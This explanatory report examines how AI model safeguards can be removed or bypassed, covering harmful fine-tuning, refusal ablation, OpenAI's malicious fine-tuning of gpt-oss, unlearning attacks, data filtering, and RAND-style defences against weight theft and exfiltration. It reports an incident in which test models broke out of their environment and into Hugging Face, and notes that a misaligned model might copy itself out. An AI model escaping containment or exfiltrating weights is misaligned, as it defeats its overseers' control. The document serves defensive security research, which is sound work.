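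Stanford HAI's comparison with open-weight models goes a little too far here, because a provider can still filter a tuned copy's outputs, monitor its use and withdraw it. But a provider that relies on screening the fine-tuning data and leaves the outputs unfiltered gives up most of that advantage.

Bowen and colleagues argue that if a model has dangerous capabilities without its guardrails, a company should develop highly reliable safeguards before offering fine-tuning. Murphy and colleagues go further and want developers to show, before releasing any fine-tunable model, that it couldn't cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. Few of today's strongest models would be likely to pass, so a company that accepted this standard would probably have to keep most of them out of its fine-tuning service.

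### Which models customers could tune in 2026

Developers mostly keep them out, though not necessarily for safety reasons. OpenAI's service for training on examples covers only the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025, and the company is closing it in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its list of products due for retirement. On 7 May 2026 the company stopped accepting organisations that had never used fine-tuning. On 2 July it cut off those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in the list.

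Existing copies will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. A copy with weakened refusals could therefore outlast the fine-tuning service, unless OpenAI finds it first.

According to Microsoft's list from May 2026, any customer could tune GPT-4.1 or the reasoning model o4-mini, but GPT-5 was open only in a private preview. A private preview is a form of vetting because it lets the provider choose its customers, though Microsoft may limit access for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

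Google has kept newer models open to fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed Gemini 3.5 Flash in August 2026. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies the grader that scores the model's answers. Murphy and colleagues trained only on example answers, so their results don't show how well refusals survive this kind of training. In December 2025, Google Cloud offered Gemini 2.5 Pro for fine-tuning on example answers. Its guide doesn't mention screening the training data, though Google may still screen it.

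Some of Google's other models have tighter limits. In June 2026 a customer wrote on Google's developer forum that access to tuning for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was restricted, and asked for permission to tune it (*Allowlist request*). The evidence on Anthropic's models is mostly second-hand. Tessl (2026), a software company, reports that businesses can still tune Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Murphy and colleagues tuned Claude 3 Haiku there in 2025, but that model was far weaker than Fable 5.

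### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Customers can also remove guardrails by accident. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, some datasets with no harmful content may weaken refusals about as much as a deliberate attack. Unusual examples or hidden patterns in the data can be enough to cause this. A plausible explanation is that a company's examples nearly always show the model answering, so training on them makes it more likely to answer and gives it little practice in declining. Adding refusals to the customer's data, one of the defences tested against the coded attack, should help here even if it fails against a determined attacker.

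The size of the effect varies a lot. When Murphy and colleagues trained two small open-weight models on harmless text alone, harmfulness stayed limited no matter how long or hard they trained. In their main attacks, changing only the harmless part of the data made some models more harmful and others less harmful. A customer therefore can't tell from reading the training examples whether the model will still refuse harmful requests.

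*TamperBench* notes that developers often test safety only on the original model, which can make its guardrails look stronger than they are. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations in addition to its 13 categories. But a company that tunes a model to answer questions about invoices has little reason to check whether the model will now also explain how to make a poison.

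## Fine-tuning weights that the attacker holds

An attacker who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights only has to get past the model's trained refusals, if it has any, and can try any number of times without anyone seeing the failed attempts.

A developer also can't take back weights it has published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. After an update in April 2025, outside evaluators found that GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If evaluators found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, the company could publish a repaired version, but every existing copy would keep working. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, more than 3 million times a month.

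Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards are already in circulation. Many users of these models probably just want fewer refusals on ordinary subjects. But altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Removing refusals

An attacker who holds a model's weights may want to extract knowledge the model already has, or to make it better at something dangerous. Extracting existing knowledge only requires removing the model's refusals, which takes little data and computing power. Adding a skill is harder because the attacker needs good examples of the dangerous task, people who can tell right answers from wrong ones, and usually far more computing power.

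*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured what an attacker gains from removing only a model's refusals. The FAR.AI researchers tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

They removed refusals in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and by refusal ablation. Refusal ablation edits the weights, without any training, so that the model can no longer produce the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal. It requires direct access to the weights, so a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can't do it.

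The researchers then estimated each model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but test knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. A model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, and the safety gap is the difference between its scores before and after the refusals are removed. For example, a model that gets 80 percent of the questions right and complies with 5 percent of the requests scores 0.04. If the attack raises compliance to 90 percent and leaves accuracy unchanged, the model scores 0.72, so the gap is 0.68.

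On the biology tests, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests. After the researchers removed the refusals, compliance rose to as much as 95 percent. Accuracy hardly changed, ranging from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest.

The gap widened with size in both families. Much of the widening comes from the larger models' greater knowledge. If the smallest and largest Llama models both complied 95 percent of the time, they would score about 0.52 and 0.81. With refusals in place, nearly all the Llama models score below 0.05, so testing only the released versions would show almost no difference between a small model and a very large one.

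The measure is rough. Each WMDP question has four options, so a model that always complied but knew nothing would still score about 0.25 by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that models may be worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones, in which case the product overstates the danger. They had no benchmark of realistic dangerous tasks with correct answers, and publishing one could be a security risk.

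Fine-tuning made the models worse at answering open-ended trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, although larger models lost less. Refusal ablation left the quality of these answers almost unchanged. Someone who has the weights may therefore be able to avoid most of the quality loss that sometimes limits jailbreaks and hosted fine-tuning. But trivia is an easy test, and an ablated model might still do worse on long technical work.

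### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI tested both kinds of attack before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers removed the model's refusals and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning. They used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two released models.

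The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training. To estimate what the most sophisticated attackers might achieve, they used OpenAI's most effective reinforcement-learning methods, which it also uses for its own reasoning models.

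An extra stage of training that rewarded compliance was enough to bring the model's refusal rate close to zero. The model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

#### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss to search the web while it answered questions from public and internal collections. In early tests, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the researchers also had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into protocols for gpt-oss to find.

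They compared the result with a helpful-only version of o3, one of OpenAI's strongest closed models at the time, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats.

| Biology test | What it measures | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
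|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that specialists seldom write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments, using protocols that aren't online | Worse | Clearly better |

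The released gpt-oss scored zero on the Gryphon questions because it refused them. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the expert score of about 20 percent. It remained below the experts at troubleshooting protocols, despite extra training on that task. On ProtocolQA, the researchers set the expert mark at 54 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

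According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. An attacker with a much smaller budget could therefore probably get a good part of the OpenAI team's improvement. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model didn't help further.

#### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a specially prepared program or file to find a hidden string of text. The model could use a terminal with common security tools and browse the web, except for sites with solutions. The researchers kept the hardest, professional-level challenges for the final test.

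After this training, scores on the professional challenges were slightly higher, but by less than the margin of error, and they remained below o3's. The team also tested the models on five "cyber ranges", small simulated networks in which an attacker has to carry out a sequence of steps. Every model failed on all five unless it got hints.

The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. When given web access, the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74 percent of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 percent. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, not because it lacked security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on such general skills, and training on a few hundred hacking puzzles did not add much.

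The researchers tried three other methods, including training on successful solutions from an early version of o3. None added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that someone would need 367 attempts with the model to solve 75 percent of the professional challenges at least once. That many attempts could be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws on its own computers, but would be much riskier for an intruder trying to stay unnoticed in a live network.

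#### The decision to release

The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The company concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models, but did not advance the frontier much. An attacker using OpenAI's own methods had failed to make it more capable than o3 overall, and o3 was below the High threshold.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The researchers applied malicious fine-tuning only to gpt-oss. They tested the other models without further fine-tuning, using jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past refusals. Fine-tuning those models in the same way would presumably have raised their scores.

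The comparison with o3 is less reassuring in biology than it sounds, because o3 was already close to the threshold. OpenAI had also begun treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The tests may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy, that their tools were simple, and that further pretraining on biology might have improved the model more. Attackers can also apply methods invented after August 2025 to the same weights.

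The researchers also warn against considering only the risk that each release adds. Each new open-weight model might be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the series could still reach a High or Critical level even if no single release looked like a mistake.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the experiments before it ran the final version on gpt-oss. One was METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR received an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, an OpenAI model the researchers used for a trial run.

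OpenAI wanted only suggestions relevant to catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve METR's public account. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

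METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Two of the urgent ones concerned ProtocolQA, which mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. An earlier version of the test had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI corrected the errors and retested all the models. OpenAI also trained the model on protocols with deliberate mistakes, in response to METR's request for practice material closer to ProtocolQA.

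OpenAI also specified the budget and expertise it assumed the attacker had, showed how results changed with more computing power per question, and reported separate scores for a model that had lost only its refusals. Those separate scores let readers see how much of the improvement came from greater willingness to answer and how much from new skill.

The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, limits it had set before testing, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them or what the preregistration involved. METR counted this request as only partly addressed. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't tell how much higher it would have had to score for OpenAI to hold it back.

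OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table lists eight as implemented, so OpenAI may also be counting the one that was partly addressed.

The review also left out attackers who build on someone else's work. For example, a biology start-up might spend heavily to retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and then publish the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights with a far smaller budget than OpenAI assumed.

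### Unlearning, and how quickly it fails

Researchers have tried to build protections that are harder to remove from the weights than refusals are. One approach is unlearning, in which the developer trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a dangerous subject while keeping the rest. If the knowledge is really gone, the model can't provide it even after an attacker removes the refusals.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested eight unlearning methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They saved copies at different stages of unlearning, which gave them 65 models, and tried to recover the unlearned biology knowledge with 11 attacks. Five attacks changed only the input, and the other six tampered with the model. Of those six, two disturbed the numbers the model computes while running, one deleted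 some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, in one case on harmless text.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the original model and four of the methods. Guessing would score about 0.25.

| Model | Before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
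| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, looks almost perfect to someone who can only send prompts, but fine-tuning brings most of the knowledge back. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, since the attackers recovered it with at most 16 training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

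Only Tamper Attack Resistance held up well against fine-tuning, but it damaged the model so badly that a developer could hardly release it as an assistant. The model often struggled to write fluently and scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original.

Developers of closed models can also use fine-tuning to get a fairly cautious estimate of what an undiscovered jailbreak might extract. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best input attack. On 60, fine-tuning also matched or beat a secret input attack that AISI supplied. This is only an estimate, because input attacks did better in a few cases and every model in the unlearning tests descended from the same small Llama model.

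Researchers who invent a defence often report that it withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack these defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. They think that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the amount an attacker needs.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

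A developer can also keep a model from learning the material in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats filtered out.

Their filter searched each document for suspicious terms and kept those with few or none, which made up over 90 percent of the total. In one version, a small classifier then read the rest and decided which to remove, sparing many harmless scientific texts. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining text. Running the two-stage version took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model.

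The filtered models did much worse than ordinary ones on questions about biological threats, but about as well on other subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text related to biological threats. The models still showed substantial resistance, which O'Brien and colleagues put at more than ten times that of earlier defences.

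The filtered models also didn't regain any dangerous knowledge when the researchers fine-tuned them on harmless Wikipedia text, whereas circuit breaking rapidly stopped working under the same training. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own use would therefore be much less likely to remove the protection by accident.

The whole 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Finding the right text to train on may be a greater obstacle, though nobody knows how great.

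Filtering can't stop an attacker from supplying the model with the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract that contained the answer to each. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it was a useful addition to filtering. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed.

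How much this matters depends on the task. Casper and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the right document could read it themselves, so a model that repeats it adds little. A model that knows the field might be much better at finding and combining the right papers, as human experts are. The researchers know of no direct test of this in large models.

The researchers also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They speculate that the false documents, while wrong in detail, made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better on the test.

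OpenAI had less success with filtering. It had removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, which had no such reduction, and the two models did similarly well in biology. This shows that a developer can't count on a filter without measuring its effect. It isn't strong evidence against the much more thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn plenty from half the text.

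Results from small models don't show whether a large model could work out dangerous facts from harmless text that passes the filter. Filtering probably suits cybersecurity less well than biology, because a model that knows nothing about software flaws can't help repair them.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Both *Deep Ignorance* and Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. The estimates were published in 2024 and 2025 and may be out of date. If they still hold, an open-weight model as capable as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, would be available between December 2026 and June 2027. Anyone could then use that model to get what Fable's classifiers had blocked.

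An overall lag can hide large differences between subjects. The fine-tuned gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's biology tests but stayed behind it in cybersecurity. General benchmark results are also weak evidence of how well a model can perform dangerous tasks after an attacker has fine-tuned it for them.

There is little public evidence about how the strongest open-weight models of 2026 behave without their refusals. Casper and colleagues, writing in March 2026, knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it for hostile fine-tuning before release. Halloran's 2026 tests of jailbreak-tuned models covered models with at most 14 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. For most large open-weight models, the published safety results therefore cover only the version with its refusals intact, which an attacker would not use.

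### The cost of altering and running the largest models

An attacker who has the weights of a very large model may still lack the hardware to use them. At the common precision of two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes. A typical server for this work has eight Nvidia H100 processors, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight H100s and could fine-tune the largest Llama model only in a compressed form that takes half the space. They couldn't apply refusal ablation to it at all.

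Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, take account of this cost. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. It distinguishes four kinds of people who might misuse an open-weight model:

- ordinary users, who run existing software and published jailbreaks
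- skilled developers with a single server and public fine-tuning tools
- professional teams that can retrain a whole model and build systems around it
- well-resourced actors with technical expertise, private data, and money and computing power comparable to a developer's

Tse and colleagues expect most of the risk from the largest models to come from well-resourced actors, because fine-tuning and running these models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

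They also explain how the protection can fail. A professional team needs to remove the refusals only once. If it publishes the result, people who don't know how to fine-tune can download a model that refuses nothing. They would still need hardware to run it, which is a real obstacle for the very largest models, though they can rent hardware. The cost that protects the public from amateurs today may also fall quickly as developers fit similar abilities into smaller models.

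Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess what a well-resourced attacker could make an open-weight model do by fine-tuning it. They consider such tests necessary before release. They also recommend lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed model's filters and account checks can reduce the risk.

Their framework sorts models into three zones. The developer can publish the weights of a green-zone model, because the risk remains broadly acceptable even if someone removes the refusals or fine-tunes the model maliciously. A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or gradual release, for example to approved researchers first. If a model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats or cyberattacks, the developer suspends the release. If the developer discovers the danger only after publishing the weights, it has to rely on others,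 such as the websites that host copies.

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 followed the gradual approach. The company, citing the risk of misuse, first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through its own service. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues describe the order of these steps but give no scores for a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals, so outsiders can't tell from the framework how the model did on the test they call necessary.

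A gradual release gives defenders time to find and repair flaws, and the developer a chance to change its mind. Researchers are working on ways to keep some control over a model after publication, such as encrypting its weights or tying it to approved hardware. Tse and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated these methods on a frontier-scale model.

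## Theft, leaks and insider access to weights

The developer of a closed model doesn't publish its weights, so an attacker has to break into a system that holds a copy or get help from someone with access to one. Developers keep many copies, and an attacker needs only one of them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, warns that an attacker can succeed against an otherwise well-protected company if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

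### The copies and who can reach them

A developer produces several versions of a model while developing the one it sells. A thief would have to do more work on some versions than on others to get useful help with any request.

| Copy | Why the developer keeps it | What a thief would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | As the starting point for post-training | Train it to follow requests. It has no trained refusals to remove |
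| Checkpoints saved during training | To restart after a fault and to test progress | Varies. An early checkpoint is a weaker model, and a late one is almost the finished product |
| Helpful-only version | To test raw capability | Nothing, apart from finding hardware to run it |
| Released model | To serve customers | Remove the refusals |
| Unreleased internal model | For the company's own work, or while it decides about a release | Depends on how much refusal training the model has had |

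Internal models can be stronger than any on sale. Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2, in August and has no current plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

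Companies also run copies with fewer refusals on their servers for long enough that theft is a concern. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, "all with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* recounts how the models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody stole weights, but the incident confirmed that such copies exist.

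RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, the service offered to the public, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. Researchers, engineers and contractors may work in several of these. Cloud companies that host the models, such as Amazon and Microsoft, bring in their own staff, so the safety of the weights presumably depends partly on people the developer didn't hire. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, says researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines, including laptops.

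Most of these people need to use the model, but few need to copy it. RAND therefore recommends that staff work with weights only through software that lets them run or study the model but makes it hard to copy the file. A testing partner can likewise work over a connection to the developer's servers. Someone who broke into the partner's systems might then be able to use the model, but wouldn't get the weights.

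RAND's experts disagreed about how many people can safely have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

### What an unmitigated copy saves the thief

Stealing the released model is nearly as bad as stealing a helpful-only version, because a thief can cheaply train away the refusals, and the other guardrails stay on the developer's servers. A helpful-only copy would still save the thief some effort and uncertainty. Fine-tuning a very large model takes more hardware than running it, and clumsy fine-tuning makes the answers worse. The developer has already done that work with its own training methods and tested the result. This might be valuable to a criminal group with no experience of training models, but an intelligence service capable of stealing the weights could surely also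 find someone to fine-tune them.

The helpful-only copy is also easier to protect, because only a few testers need it and it can stay on an isolated system. The released model has to run on many servers that exchange data with customers. A company that secured its helpful-only versions but neglected the released one would leave most of the danger in place.

### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of security

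For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers in the three weakest classes.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of one operation | Examples of measures |
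|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Interfaces that hinder copying, approval by more than one person |
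| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights even while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

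RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 should stop. Whether a model needs SL5 rather than SL4 therefore depends on how badly a government wants it. SL3 is the first level with defences designed for insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2. A company whose researchers keep weights on laptops wouldn't meet even the SL2 benchmark.

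RAND also lists 38 kinds of attack in nine categories. Four cover fairly ordinary hacking, such as running unauthorised code, stealing passwords, and breaking or bypassing access controls. Another four cover eavesdropping, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and pressure on people, from bribery to planting a job candidate. The ninth is specific to AI and includes attempts to reproduce a model from its answers. Good protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, because an attack in any category may reach the weights.

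The experts rated each attack's feasibility for each class of attacker from 1 to 5. They rated eight attacks as probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for states. A company that plans only for criminals may never have considered these attacks. The ratings are rough averages of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but agreed much less about what states can do.

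They disagreed more deeply about the top two levels. A few thought SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because it assumes a strong attacker will have secret ways through some of them. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

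### Efforts to reach SL5

In March 2025, engineers and security specialists founded the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. By then, a company that has prepared properly should be able to switch to SL5 within six months. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

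The draft puts the weights of the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network that has no outside connection. Only code that has passed tests and carries a valid digital signature can run there. Each enclave occupies a single building, and data transfers above a fixed rate have to use encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this would make it difficult to train one model across several sites.

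The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Today's commercial AI chips lack some of the protection the draft requires, and their makers generally don't promise that the chips will withstand physical attack. The draft mentions that a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of the building, but leaves specific defences against this to later versions. Those defences look more urgent after OpenAI's July incident, in which models found their own way out of what the company had described as a highly isolated environment.

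RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that developers could build SL5 facilities today with proven technology, including links that physically carry data in only one direction. The two findings are largely compatible because the 2024 conclusion concerned internet-connected systems made from standard products, whereas the new design is restricted to fixed software, little connectivity and tightly limited physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would protect a trained model while people use it, but copies that researchers were still training or altering elsewhere would need separate protection.

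### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights are much larger than its written answers, so a developer can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Answers still get out easily, but copying out the weights takes a long time.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each. That is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits.

time to copy = size in bits ÷ bits per second

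At 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second, the copy takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits (10⁷ bits) per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days. A page of 500 words is roughly 24,000 bits, so the slower connection could still carry about 400 pages of answers every second.

Extra time gives the defender more chances to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple formula for this:

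chance of finishing undetected = (1 − p)ᵀ

Here p is the chance of detection on any one day and T is the number of days the copying takes. If p is 10 percent, a thief who needs 2.2 hours succeeds about 99 percent of the time, and one who needs 9.3 days succeeds about 38 percent of the time. At 1 megabit per second, the copying would take 93 days and the chance of success would fall below 1 in 10,000. The 10 percent is invented, and a real intruder may be easy to spot in the first hour or may never be easy to spot. But the example shows why making a limit on transfer speed ten times tighter can cut the thief's chance of success by much more than a factor of ten.

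Brown and colleagues also warn that a thief could compress the weights far more than developers normally do, shortening some thefts from months to days. Their experiments used fairly small open-weight models, so it isn't clear how well this would work on a frontier model. To be safe, a developer should calculate its limit from the smallest version worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the file on its servers.

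An intruder might also hide pieces of the weights in answers that look ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking answers against what the model should have produced, since hidden data would cause deviations. Brown and colleagues favour forensic watermarks, which are hidden marks in the weights that help a developer trace a stolen copy. These are cheap but useful only after the theft.

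RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them an extremely useful defence with little disruption to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How well a limit works probably depends on the service. A system that produces text for a few thousand analysts needs little outgoing bandwidth, while one that generates video for the public needs an enormous amount. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software undetected. They say the method assumes that the model is much larger than the output people need from it.

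Network limits do not stop someone from physically carrying the weights out. A pocket-sized drive can hold a trillion bytes, so the higher RAND levels also restrict who may enter the room and which devices they may bring.

### Which attackers developers say they can stop

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are safeguards and security measures for more dangerous models. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at "sophisticated non-state actors". Two people have to approve access to model weights, only approved software runs on company devices, and there are "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. RAND doesn't list hardware-enforced limits of this kind until SL4, so Anthropic was ahead of its stated level in at least one respect, although a preliminary version may be much weaker than the one RAND describes.

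The policy in force at the time required Anthropic to check that it was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal weights, as Anthropic put it. The requirement also covered state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not those that target the company specifically.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed its promised protection against insiders. The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider a state has compromised. RAND's third class of attacker includes, for example, a senior member of the research team acting alone, so ASL-3 seems to promise less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3. If "insider" is defined broadly enough to include engineers at cloud companies, the exclusion could also cover many people whom Anthropic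 neither employs nor supervises.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving states out, because a government with a serious weapons programme hardly needs a chatbot's help to recreate a known pathogen, the kind of misuse that most worried developers in 2025. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where a better model could help even an expert team, and weakest for models that speed up AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to want those models badly, because whoever had one could use it to build the next.

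Anthropic's more recent documents give security more prominence. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models as a priority, which is a goal, not a claim about which attackers it can already keep out. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), offensive cyber ability has no chapter or formal rating in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, yet it prompted more of the changes in that document than anything else, including some to the appendix on weight security.

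Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale directly. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security roughly equal to SL2 for models that reach its first thresholds in biology and cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lists security measures for a model with High capability, such as layered defences and independent audits, but does not specify which of RAND's classes of attacker they should stop.

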